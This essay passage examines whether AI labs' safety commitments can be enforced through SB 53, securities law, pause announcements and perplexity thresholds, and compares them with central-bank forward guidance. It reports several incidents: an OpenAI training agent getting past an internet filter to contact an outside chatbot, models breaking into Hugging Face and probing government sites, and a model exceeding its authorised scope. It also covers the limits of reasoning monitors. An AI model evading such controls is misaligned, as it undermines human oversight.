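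OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons. Clarifying a rule in a report on the model it affects is a poor substitute, especially if the clarification changes what the rule requires.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed. The first test of SB 53 has therefore left open whether a company can avoid a penalty by showing that its own text was unclear.

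In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said he thought the internal model involved had met the framework's Critical definition for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards in place before continuing development. The Midas Project's founder also thought a plain reading put the model at Critical. If they were right, the framework's halt rule applied before any release, and breaking it could violate SB 53. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because the rule depends on OpenAI's own determination.

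### What investors can sue over

US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors. Companies complained that this discouraged honest forecasts, because shareholders sued whenever one turned out to be wrong. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects listed companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements. These statements include management's plans and objectives for the company's products, so a promise to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready would probably qualify.

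A company can get the protection in two main ways. The first is to identify the statement as forward-looking and accompany it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. These warnings must be specific to the company, because standard legal phrases are not enough. The federal appeals court that covers California held in a 2010 case involving the laser maker Cutera that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant under this method. A company that does not use the first method is still protected unless the person suing proves that it actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

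Such a warning can work as an escape clause for a safety promise. Suppose a company writes that it plans to delay dangerous models, but warns that competition may lead it to release them anyway. If it later releases one, shareholders will have trouble claiming that the company misled them. The company faces almost no penalty for using this escape clause, unlike the one in Lohmann's model.

The 1995 law doesn't protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. Courts can still consider whether the prospectus contained enough warnings. The company is liable to buyers for material errors in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if the errors were innocent.

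| Statement | In an IPO prospectus | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model's ability to help make weapons" | The company can be liable if this is materially false, even by mistake | Investors generally have to show that the company knew or was reckless |
| "We plan to have the safeguard ready before release" | No statutory protection for forward-looking statements | Protected from private lawsuits if suitable warnings accompany it |
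| "Safety is central to our work" | Usually too vague to support a claim | Usually too vague to support a claim |

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The ban on defrauding investors already applied to it as a private company, but it now has far more shareholders who can sue, and a daily market price that helps them prove a loss. It must publish regular financial reports, and investors may rely on what its executives say in speeches and blog posts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already publicly traded, so their safety statements have been subject to these rules from the start, although Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company.

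Shareholders are poorly suited to enforcing safety promises. If a company breaks a promise by releasing a profitable model and its share price rises, shareholders have no loss to sue over, even if the release puts the public at risk. They are most likely to sue after an accident, which is too late to prevent it.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to do this, provided they own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company were listed, shares worth $2 million would be enough, which is far less than 2 percent of Anthropic. However, the law gives directors wide discretion in how they balance the two.

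### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, mostly presents safety as a source of business risk. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One is that models may develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. The company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

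In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's filing describes decisions to release a model as judgement calls. Anthropic warns investors that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

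An earlier draft was just as frank about commercial pressure. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic called frequent, overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic also described safety work as "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns, and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and staff. Safety frameworks rarely include this information, which helps in predicting whether the company will pause.

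Anthropic's prospectus includes at least one promise about safety. As thezvi reads it, the company will bring in embedded outside evaluators but will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does the same. He also thought the prospectus understated both the danger and how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. That would be an odd result of a law meant to stop companies from overstating their strengths, but it is plausible, because a company that tells investors it will give up revenue for safety risks a lawsuit if it doesn't and may frighten them if it does.

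Amodei was much less cautious when the shares began trading. He said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure and would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap*. This sounds like an unconditional promise to delay, whatever rivals do, but he didn't say how much confidence was necessary or who would judge it. An investor who relied on the speech would find it hard to prove a breach, and the prospectus had already warned about the uncertainty.

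### Does liability make texts more accurate or more vague?

The law treats statements about the present differently from promises. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a US appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. This gives companies a reason to disclose incidents accurately. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets in 2025.

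Courts are more forgiving of general assurances. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), another federal appeals court dismissed investors' claims about a health insurer's statements on its commitment to legal compliance because the statements were too generic to rely on. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that "we take safety seriously" is safer to publish than a threshold and a halt rule. Similarly, critics could allege that OpenAI had breached its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex only because the framework contained a definite requirement.

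In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

A good argument for this arrangement is that thresholds for future models are partly guesses, and a company might stop publishing them if every guess could lead to a penalty. A separate voluntary policy lets it be more ambitious. But the company can also put its firmest promises in that policy, where the attorney general can't directly enforce them. When Anthropic separated the two documents, the pause commitment was still in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic removed it two months later.

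Anthropic probably didn't remove the pause commitment to avoid liability. Karnofsky had begun arguing for a new policy in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if the pause had been in the compliance framework. Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both anyway. Keeping the pause out of the compliance framework would have mattered if Anthropic had kept the commitment and then ignored it.

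The compliance framework is also broader than the voluntary policy in some respects. It covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic dropped from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The legal requirement may have made Anthropic more comfortable narrowing the voluntary policy, although the company did not give this as a reason.

Readers still have to work out which document binds the company. In July 2026, Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments described both its voluntary policy and the document the law requires. The voluntary policy also has some legal force. If Anthropic claimed to be following it while knowingly doing something else, the claim could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

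Of these laws, SB 53 gives companies the most room to promise less, because it enforces whatever they choose to write. The EU code makes that harder by requiring measurable tiers, including one that the company has not yet reached. California could require similar tiers, as well as notice before a company weakens a commitment. Companies would then gain less by being vague, and outsiders would have time to object before a change took effect.

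## November 2026: a conditional delay at Anthropic and thresholds without numbers at OpenAI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement about slowing down AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model and would wait before using new models to build their successors. OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry but didn't say where to set them. Amodei's statement was a personal essay and OpenAI's was a blog post, so neither amended a safety framework.

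### From the September essay to the White House Accord

Amodei had already called for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with other countries, including China (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wanted them because, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, he said "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

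The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would also admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank regulators, because banks listen to regulators who can impose serious penalties.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei later wrote that the steps proposed in the accord were similar to his plan for evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so Karpf's objection applies to it too.

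### Anthropic's six weeks

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

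Anthropic's promise to wait longer is a conditional commitment with a date and an action but no published test. The company named two aims, protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and described its work towards them. Mathur reports that it set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software with its own, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

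These figures measure effort. An outsider who knows that Anthropic fixed 18,000 issues still can't tell how many remain or how many Anthropic would accept. The company could have published a target, such as an outside team failing to copy the weights from the new clusters after trying for a month. Without one, Anthropic could start pretraining in January or in June and be equally consistent with what it said.

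Anthropic also judges whether it has made enough progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post of 2 December, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The author concludes that nobody else could audit the schedule. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, whom it could ask to confirm the dates and report what changed between them.

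Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay is real. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft. This was very probably the same delay, and Anthropic had a strong reason to describe it accurately because it was liable for errors in the prospectus.

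But the prospectus also gave investors reason not to expect much more. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), notes its warning that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A month later, Amodei was describing the company's own model development or release timelines.

#### "Steps which we hope to formalize"

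In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's measures first steps towards following his proposed legislation voluntarily, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". This wording does not commit Anthropic to formalising them. "Hope" is weaker even than "aim", which at least implies that the company is working on it.

Formalising them could mean adding them to the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to the compliance framework that California law requires Anthropic to follow. Anthropic had withdrawn its general pause commitment in February, so the delay went beyond what the policy required, and the company deserves credit for that. However, outsiders trying to predict its next decision have only this precedent to go on, and Anthropic itself chose the circumstances in which it was set.

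Amodei makes a much larger conditional statement in passing. He thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that companies can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a change in what Anthropic believes, so no outsider could show that it had been met.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Customers can at least check a pause like this, because they can see whether a product is on sale. Tech Trenches describes the pause as lasting until the classifiers that block misuse improve. It seems to cover only some models, because Tech Trenches also lists two Anthropic releases on 9 November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

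### The fourteen-day wait

Anthropic was more specific about how it will use new models internally. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the wait experimental and presented it as a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human guidance.

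A number of days is easy to check, but an outsider would also need to know which models advance the frontier and which research counts. Tech Trenches says Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Suppose an engineer uses a new model on its third day to speed up the software that trains small models for safety experiments. If the same software later trains Anthropic's next flagship, it is hard to say whether the engineer broke the rule. Amodei suggested an evaluator could judge such cases. Anthropic could also log every research job that uses a new model during the 14 days and let the evaluator read the log.

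The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, concluded that Anthropic's 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

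The likely reason is that Anthropic's researchers keep working while pretraining is delayed, so they can start it in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. The 14-day wait interrupts the use of AI in research and recurs with every major model, so it should matter more if AI is already responsible for much of the progress. METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

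Lifland's figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they depend on Anthropic keeping the wait in place for much longer than an experiment might last. His group also wants a far greater slowdown than Amodei does. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to judge a commitment by the number of weeks in the headline.

#### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the period. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. He asks for a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This requirement is sensible, but Anthropic's own delay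 would not meet it because the company decides privately when its safety work is good enough.

Anthropic had circulated a narrower bill in October, according to Tech Trenches. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind after the criticism of the draft, but legislators won't know which version Anthropic will support until they see new bill text.

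### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, came from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes two principles in it. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can change as confidence in safety techniques grows. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

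The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, as it does under the rule-out standard. But OpenAI named no threshold, gave no date and proposed no body to enforce the limits. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, but Downes overlooks what OpenAI did specify, which was the subject of the first test and a possible way to measure progress towards it.

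OpenAI said the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to A News. Brockman had explained the concern earlier in November, saying in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

The proposal would extend a rule like the Preparedness Framework's halt at Critical to OpenAI's competitors. In September, Altman had said companies needn't wait for legislation to start earning public confidence, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. By November, OpenAI was stressing that careful companies need common standards so they don't lose ground, which is compatible with the September position but, unlike it, doesn't commit OpenAI to act first.

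### How perplexity works

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also gives the company's scores.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If an older model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 25 percent, their product is 1/64. The fourth root of 1/64 is about 0.35, the geometric mean of the four probabilities. The perplexity is 1 divided by this, or 2.83, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens.

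A newer model gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent. The product is 1/16, the average is 0.5, and the perplexity is 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. It would be 1.04 for the older model and 0.69 for the newer one.

OpenAI's main test text is a fixed sample of its own internal code. The table shows converted versions of the company's figures, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

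| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

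Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor models better. He gives a successor to the monitors that read models' reasoning as an example of an adequate advance. He does not propose a figure for the limit. The range in the last row is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, not a proposed limit.

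#### The weaknesses Pachocki acknowledged

Pachocki listed four problems with his measure. One is that developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't comparable. They also divide text into tokens differently. If the older model in the example had divided the same text into two tokens and given it the same overall probability of 1/64, its perplexity would have been 8 instead of 2.83, even though it predicted the text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and token system, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies could measure uncertainty per byte, which doesn't depend on how a model divides the text.

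Perplexity also doesn't directly measure the abilities people worry about. A regulator can't tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model can help make a pathogen. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. He still argues for a limit, because large jumps in performance bring surprises and developers should have better monitoring in place before the next jump.

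The third weakness, which seems the most serious for a safety threshold, is that perplexity does not capture improvements made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. It would also encourage a company close to the limit to put more effort into later stages of training.

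Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so there is a floor that no model can get below, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable uncertainty, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. If the floor is 0.30, the second improvement would remove only about a sixth. Equal steps on the graph may therefore represent very different gains in ability, and evenly spaced limits could become much too permissive near the floor.

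The record itself is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz reports that researcher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small.

Even so, perplexity has a practical advantage over most capability thresholds. A developer can measure it without eliciting dangerous behaviour from a model, and an auditor with a secret test text could repeat the measurement. It would probably work best as a trigger for fuller testing, which is how the developer Magic used its coding score.

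### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI supported its proposal by citing the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause, which came a month after it paused reinforcement learning following the Hugging Face incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models.

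The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Like Anthropic's delay, the pause therefore depended on the company's own judgement.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced when it became confident or which safeguard was decisive. The best evidence is its 18 November account, reported by IT之家, that it halted training and testing for 11 days after a containment failure in September. If this was the same pause, and it began between 20 and 25 September, it ended between 1 and 6 October. OpenAI has since described its monitoring and containment in much more detail, but outsiders can't tell which of those measures existed in early October.

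The pause covered more kinds of work than Anthropic's delay, which left research running, but it was much shorter. It was also a response to a failure, whereas Anthropic said it had acted before one occurred.

Later in September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

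This was a costly decision, but OpenAI has not published how often a model may exceed its authority before it becomes unfit for release. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outsiders could read the new model's test results but had no threshold from the earlier decision to compare them with. OpenAI could still provide one by publishing the rate at which GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved.

### Investors and critics

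Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. The rise could have several explanations other than investors rewarding caution. Tech Trenches says that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which would have forced some funds to buy the shares. Nolan mentions rumours from the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed.

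Investors could also have read about a delay five weeks earlier in the prospectus, so only its exact length, the possible extension and the 14-day wait were new. The price move doesn't show that investors liked any of these. At most, it suggests that other influences on the price that day outweighed any harm they saw in the delay.

Safety researchers were divided over how much the measures would achieve. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and welcomed the idea of waiting periods, but he thinks making the risks very small would take years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would also rather cap the computing power used for AI research than set thresholds based on capabilities, because the science of assessing risk is too weak to avoid contested judgements. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei on state laws and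 liability. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", and doubts that the benefit of the company's example outweighs the harm of the competition it adds.

Other critics focused on the timing of the warnings. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and argues that the company's warnings repeatedly coincide with product launches and fundraising. The author admits he can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any warning would fall close to a launch.

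OpenAI received more praise for publishing its perplexity scores than for the statement that followed. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Mowshowitz both welcomed the disclosure and urged other companies to do the same. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains equivalent figures, and he wants Anthropic to release them.

Anthropic had not published its scores by 2 December. Mowshowitz suggested an innocent explanation: the company was in the quiet period after its stock market listing until 14 December, and publishing the scores could raise legal questions about why they weren't in its prospectus. Its silence before that date is weak evidence about the scores. Anthropic will find its silence harder to justify afterwards, particularly since Microsoft, also a listed company, has already published a score.

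## Central banks: two conditional promises about interest rates

Few AI companies have reached the conditions in their commitments, so there are few outcomes to learn from. Central banks have a longer record of saying what they will do with interest rates if the economy changes in a certain way, and anyone can compare those statements with what the banks did. The Bank of England made such a statement in August 2013, and the Reserve Bank of Australia made a series of them from March 2020. Both banks badly misjudged when their conditions would be met.

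### Why central banks announce future decisions

A central bank sets the interest rate on very short-term lending, but households and businesses often borrow for years at a time. The rate on a three-year loan depends largely on what lenders expect the short-term rate to be over those years. If they expect 0.5 percent in the first year, 1.5 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the third, they will charge about 1.5 percent, plus something for risk. If the central bank convinces them that the rate will stay at 0.5 percent throughout, they will charge about one percentage point less, even though the bank has not changed today's rate.

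Central banks call such statements forward guidance. They rely on it most when their rate is close to zero and they have little room to cut it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance* adds that guidance can make lenders less uncertain, which reduces the premium they charge for risk.

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) distinguished two kinds of central bank guidance. A bank giving Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, says what it expects to do, given what it expects to happen. Odyssean guidance is a promise to do something the bank may later regret. It is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Oliver Habryka, Anthropic employees used the same image for their scaling policy.

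In a footnote, the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) describes a binding promise that a central bank could make to keep its rate at the minimum for longer than it otherwise would. This would help the economy now but lead to higher inflation later. Once that inflation arrived, the bank would want to raise rates and would be tempted to break its promise, as Kydland and Prescott described.

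People can respond in opposite ways to the same statement, depending on which kind of guidance they think it is. If a central bank says that rates will stay low for three years, people who take this as a promise have a reason to borrow and spend, while people who take it as a forecast may conclude that the bank expects the economy to be weak for three years, and save instead. The Bank of England acknowledged this risk when it announced its guidance.

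It also compared three forms of guidance. A phrase such as "for an extended period" leaves the bank free to respond to events, but its meaning is unclear. A date is easy to understand, but almost any change in the economy will make it wrong. With a condition, people can tell how the bank will respond to events, provided they know the current figures and roughly where those are heading. The Bank chose a condition. It warned that if a date changed and people had not realised it depended on the economy, they might believe the bank "had simply reneged". Something close to this happened in Australia in 2022.

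In its review, the Reserve Bank of Australia says that academic research on balance favours promises based on conditions over those based on dates, because they hold up better when circumstances change, although dates can have a stronger effect when rates are near their minimum. Citing a cross-country study by Ehrmann and colleagues (2019), the bank also says that central banks have used all the main forms of these promises, with varying success.

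### The Bank of England's 7 percent

On 7 August 2013, the Bank of England announced that its Monetary Policy Committee intended not to raise its main interest rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, had fallen to 7 percent. The committee used the unemployment rate as a stand-in for slack in the economy, meaning unused capacity such as people without work and firms without enough customers. It aimed to keep rates low until the economy had much less slack.

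The committee had considered more direct measures. The output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce, is very nearly what the committee cared about, but nobody can observe it. GDP growth is easier to follow, but statisticians revise it heavily. The Bank of England found that since 1993, first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3 percent four times, and revisions had erased two of those rises within six months. The latest data showed five such rises, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. A bank that tied its promise to growth could have acted on a rise that statisticians later revised away.

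Unemployment figures come out every month, are revised little afterwards and are understood by the public. The Bank therefore chose a measure that outsiders could check, even though it was less direct. AI developers face a similar choice between a biology quiz, which is easier for outsiders to check, and a laboratory trial with novices, which is more direct.

#### A threshold, not a trigger

The Bank called 7 percent a threshold, meaning a level at which the committee would reconsider its policy. Carney (2013), the Bank's governor, described it to the chancellor, George Osborne, as a "way station". The Bank rejected the idea of a trigger, which it defined as a level at which it would start raising rates whatever the circumstances, because no single figure sums up an economy.

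In AI safety frameworks, a capability threshold usually works more like a trigger in the Bank's sense, because a model that crosses it must have certain safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 autonomy checkpoint was a threshold in the Bank's sense, because reaching it prompted more testing but did not automatically require safeguards.

The Bank also published three conditions, which it called knockouts, that would cancel the guidance early:

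- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation in 18 to 24 months would be 2.5 percent or higher. Its target was 2 percent.
- People's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not contain by other means.

These three knockouts were escape clauses, and the Bank divided the power to use them. The committee judged future inflation itself. The Bank conceded that this gave only partial protection, because a committee that misjudged slack would probably misjudge inflation too. To judge people's expectations of inflation, the committee would consult outside evidence such as surveys and market prices. A different committee would make the decision about financial stability, and the Bank promised to publish that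 decision. The Bank put all three knockouts in the main announcement, whereas Anthropic later put its clause about rivals in a footnote.

#### How people heard it

The committee published its condition with a forecast, in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), that unemployment was as likely to reach 7 percent before the third quarter of 2016 as after it. That is a much weaker claim than saying unemployment would take three years to reach 7 percent. Carney also wrote that the Bank was not promising to keep rates low "for a particular period of time".

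Some newspapers and websites focused on when rates might rise. City A.M.'s headline, *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, did not mention unemployment. HuffPost UK said Osborne could plan for rates of 0.5 percent beyond the next general election.

Reports of the promise also used stronger verbs than the committee, which had written that it "intends not to raise" the rate. By December, *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), from the government's fiscal watchdog, the OBR, reported the Bank as saying that it "will not consider" a rise, although Carney's own letter had come close to saying this. RTTNews' *U.K. Jobless Rate Likely To Fall More Rapidly* (2013) said that Carney had "pledged" to hold the rate.

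### How the Bank neared its threshold with slack remaining

In November 2013, the Bank brought its forecast forward. It now thought unemployment would more likely than not reach 7 percent by the third quarter of 2015, and put the chance of this happening by the end of 2014 at about two in five, according to RTTNews. But unemployment figures take about six weeks to appear, and later figures showed that the rate had already averaged 7.1 percent from September to November 2013. Unemployment had therefore almost fallen to 7 percent when the Bank judged it fairly unlikely to do so within a year.

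The economy grew by 1.9 percent in 2013, the most in six years, but output per worker barely improved, so firms met the extra demand by hiring. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) records that almost half a million more people had found work since August.

The Bank had known that the unemployment rate could be misleading. In 2013 it worried mainly that people would stop looking for work, because the statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. Suppose a labour force of 1,000 includes 78 unemployed people, a rate of 7.8 percent. If nine of them stop looking, 69 out of 991 remain, and the rate falls to about 7 percent without any new jobs.

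The labour force was growing and the jobs were real, but the unemployment rate alone did not show how much slack remained in the economy. In February 2014, the committee estimated that slack still amounted to 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. About half of this was the difference between actual unemployment and the rate the committee thought the economy could sustain in the medium term. Bank staff had put that sustainable rate at around 6.5 percent the previous August and now put it between 6 and 6.5 percent. Most of the rest came from people who had jobs but wanted longer hours, whom the unemployment rate leaves out.

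The committee therefore held its rate at 0.5 percent and issued new guidance to apply once unemployment reached 7 percent. It would try to use up the remaining slack in the economy over two to three years. It expected to raise rates only gradually, to a level well below the 5 percent that had been normal before the financial crisis. The new guidance contained no numerical threshold like the 7 percent. Carney said the recovery was "neither balanced nor sustainable", according to Out-Law News' *Bank of England ends link between unemployment and interest rates*.

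#### Did the Bank keep its word?

The Bank had said that it would not raise interest rates before unemployment fell to 7 percent, and that it would then reconsider. It did not raise rates, and it reconsidered slightly early, when unemployment was 7.1 percent. The survey behind that figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way, so the difference meant little.

A trigger, meaning a promise to raise rates once unemployment fell to 7 percent, would have worked badly. Inflation had fallen to the 2 percent target and pay had risen by only 0.9 percent over the year, so the Bank would soon have had to choose between breaking the promise and slowing the economy for no good reason.

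The reassessment depended on estimates that outsiders could not observe, including one that the Bank's staff had just lowered. A suspicious reader could say that the Bank had changed its criteria after making the promise. Low inflation and weak pay growth make the Bank's explanation more convincing, because one would expect both if the economy still had slack. A developer that reconsidered its position when it reached a capability threshold would find it much harder to produce similar public evidence. It would also be keeping the discretion that a safety commitment is supposed to remove.

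Professional forecasters seem to have understood that 7 percent unemployment was not a trigger for a rate rise. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting 5 and 6 February 2014* (2014) report that respondents to a Reuters survey had brought forward their expected date for 7 percent unemployment by about a year, but their expected date for the first rate rise by only three months, from August to May 2015. If they had thought of 7 percent as a trigger, they would have moved both dates by about the same amount. The Bank also believed that most businesses knew about the guidance and had become more confident because of it.

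### Australia and the year 2024

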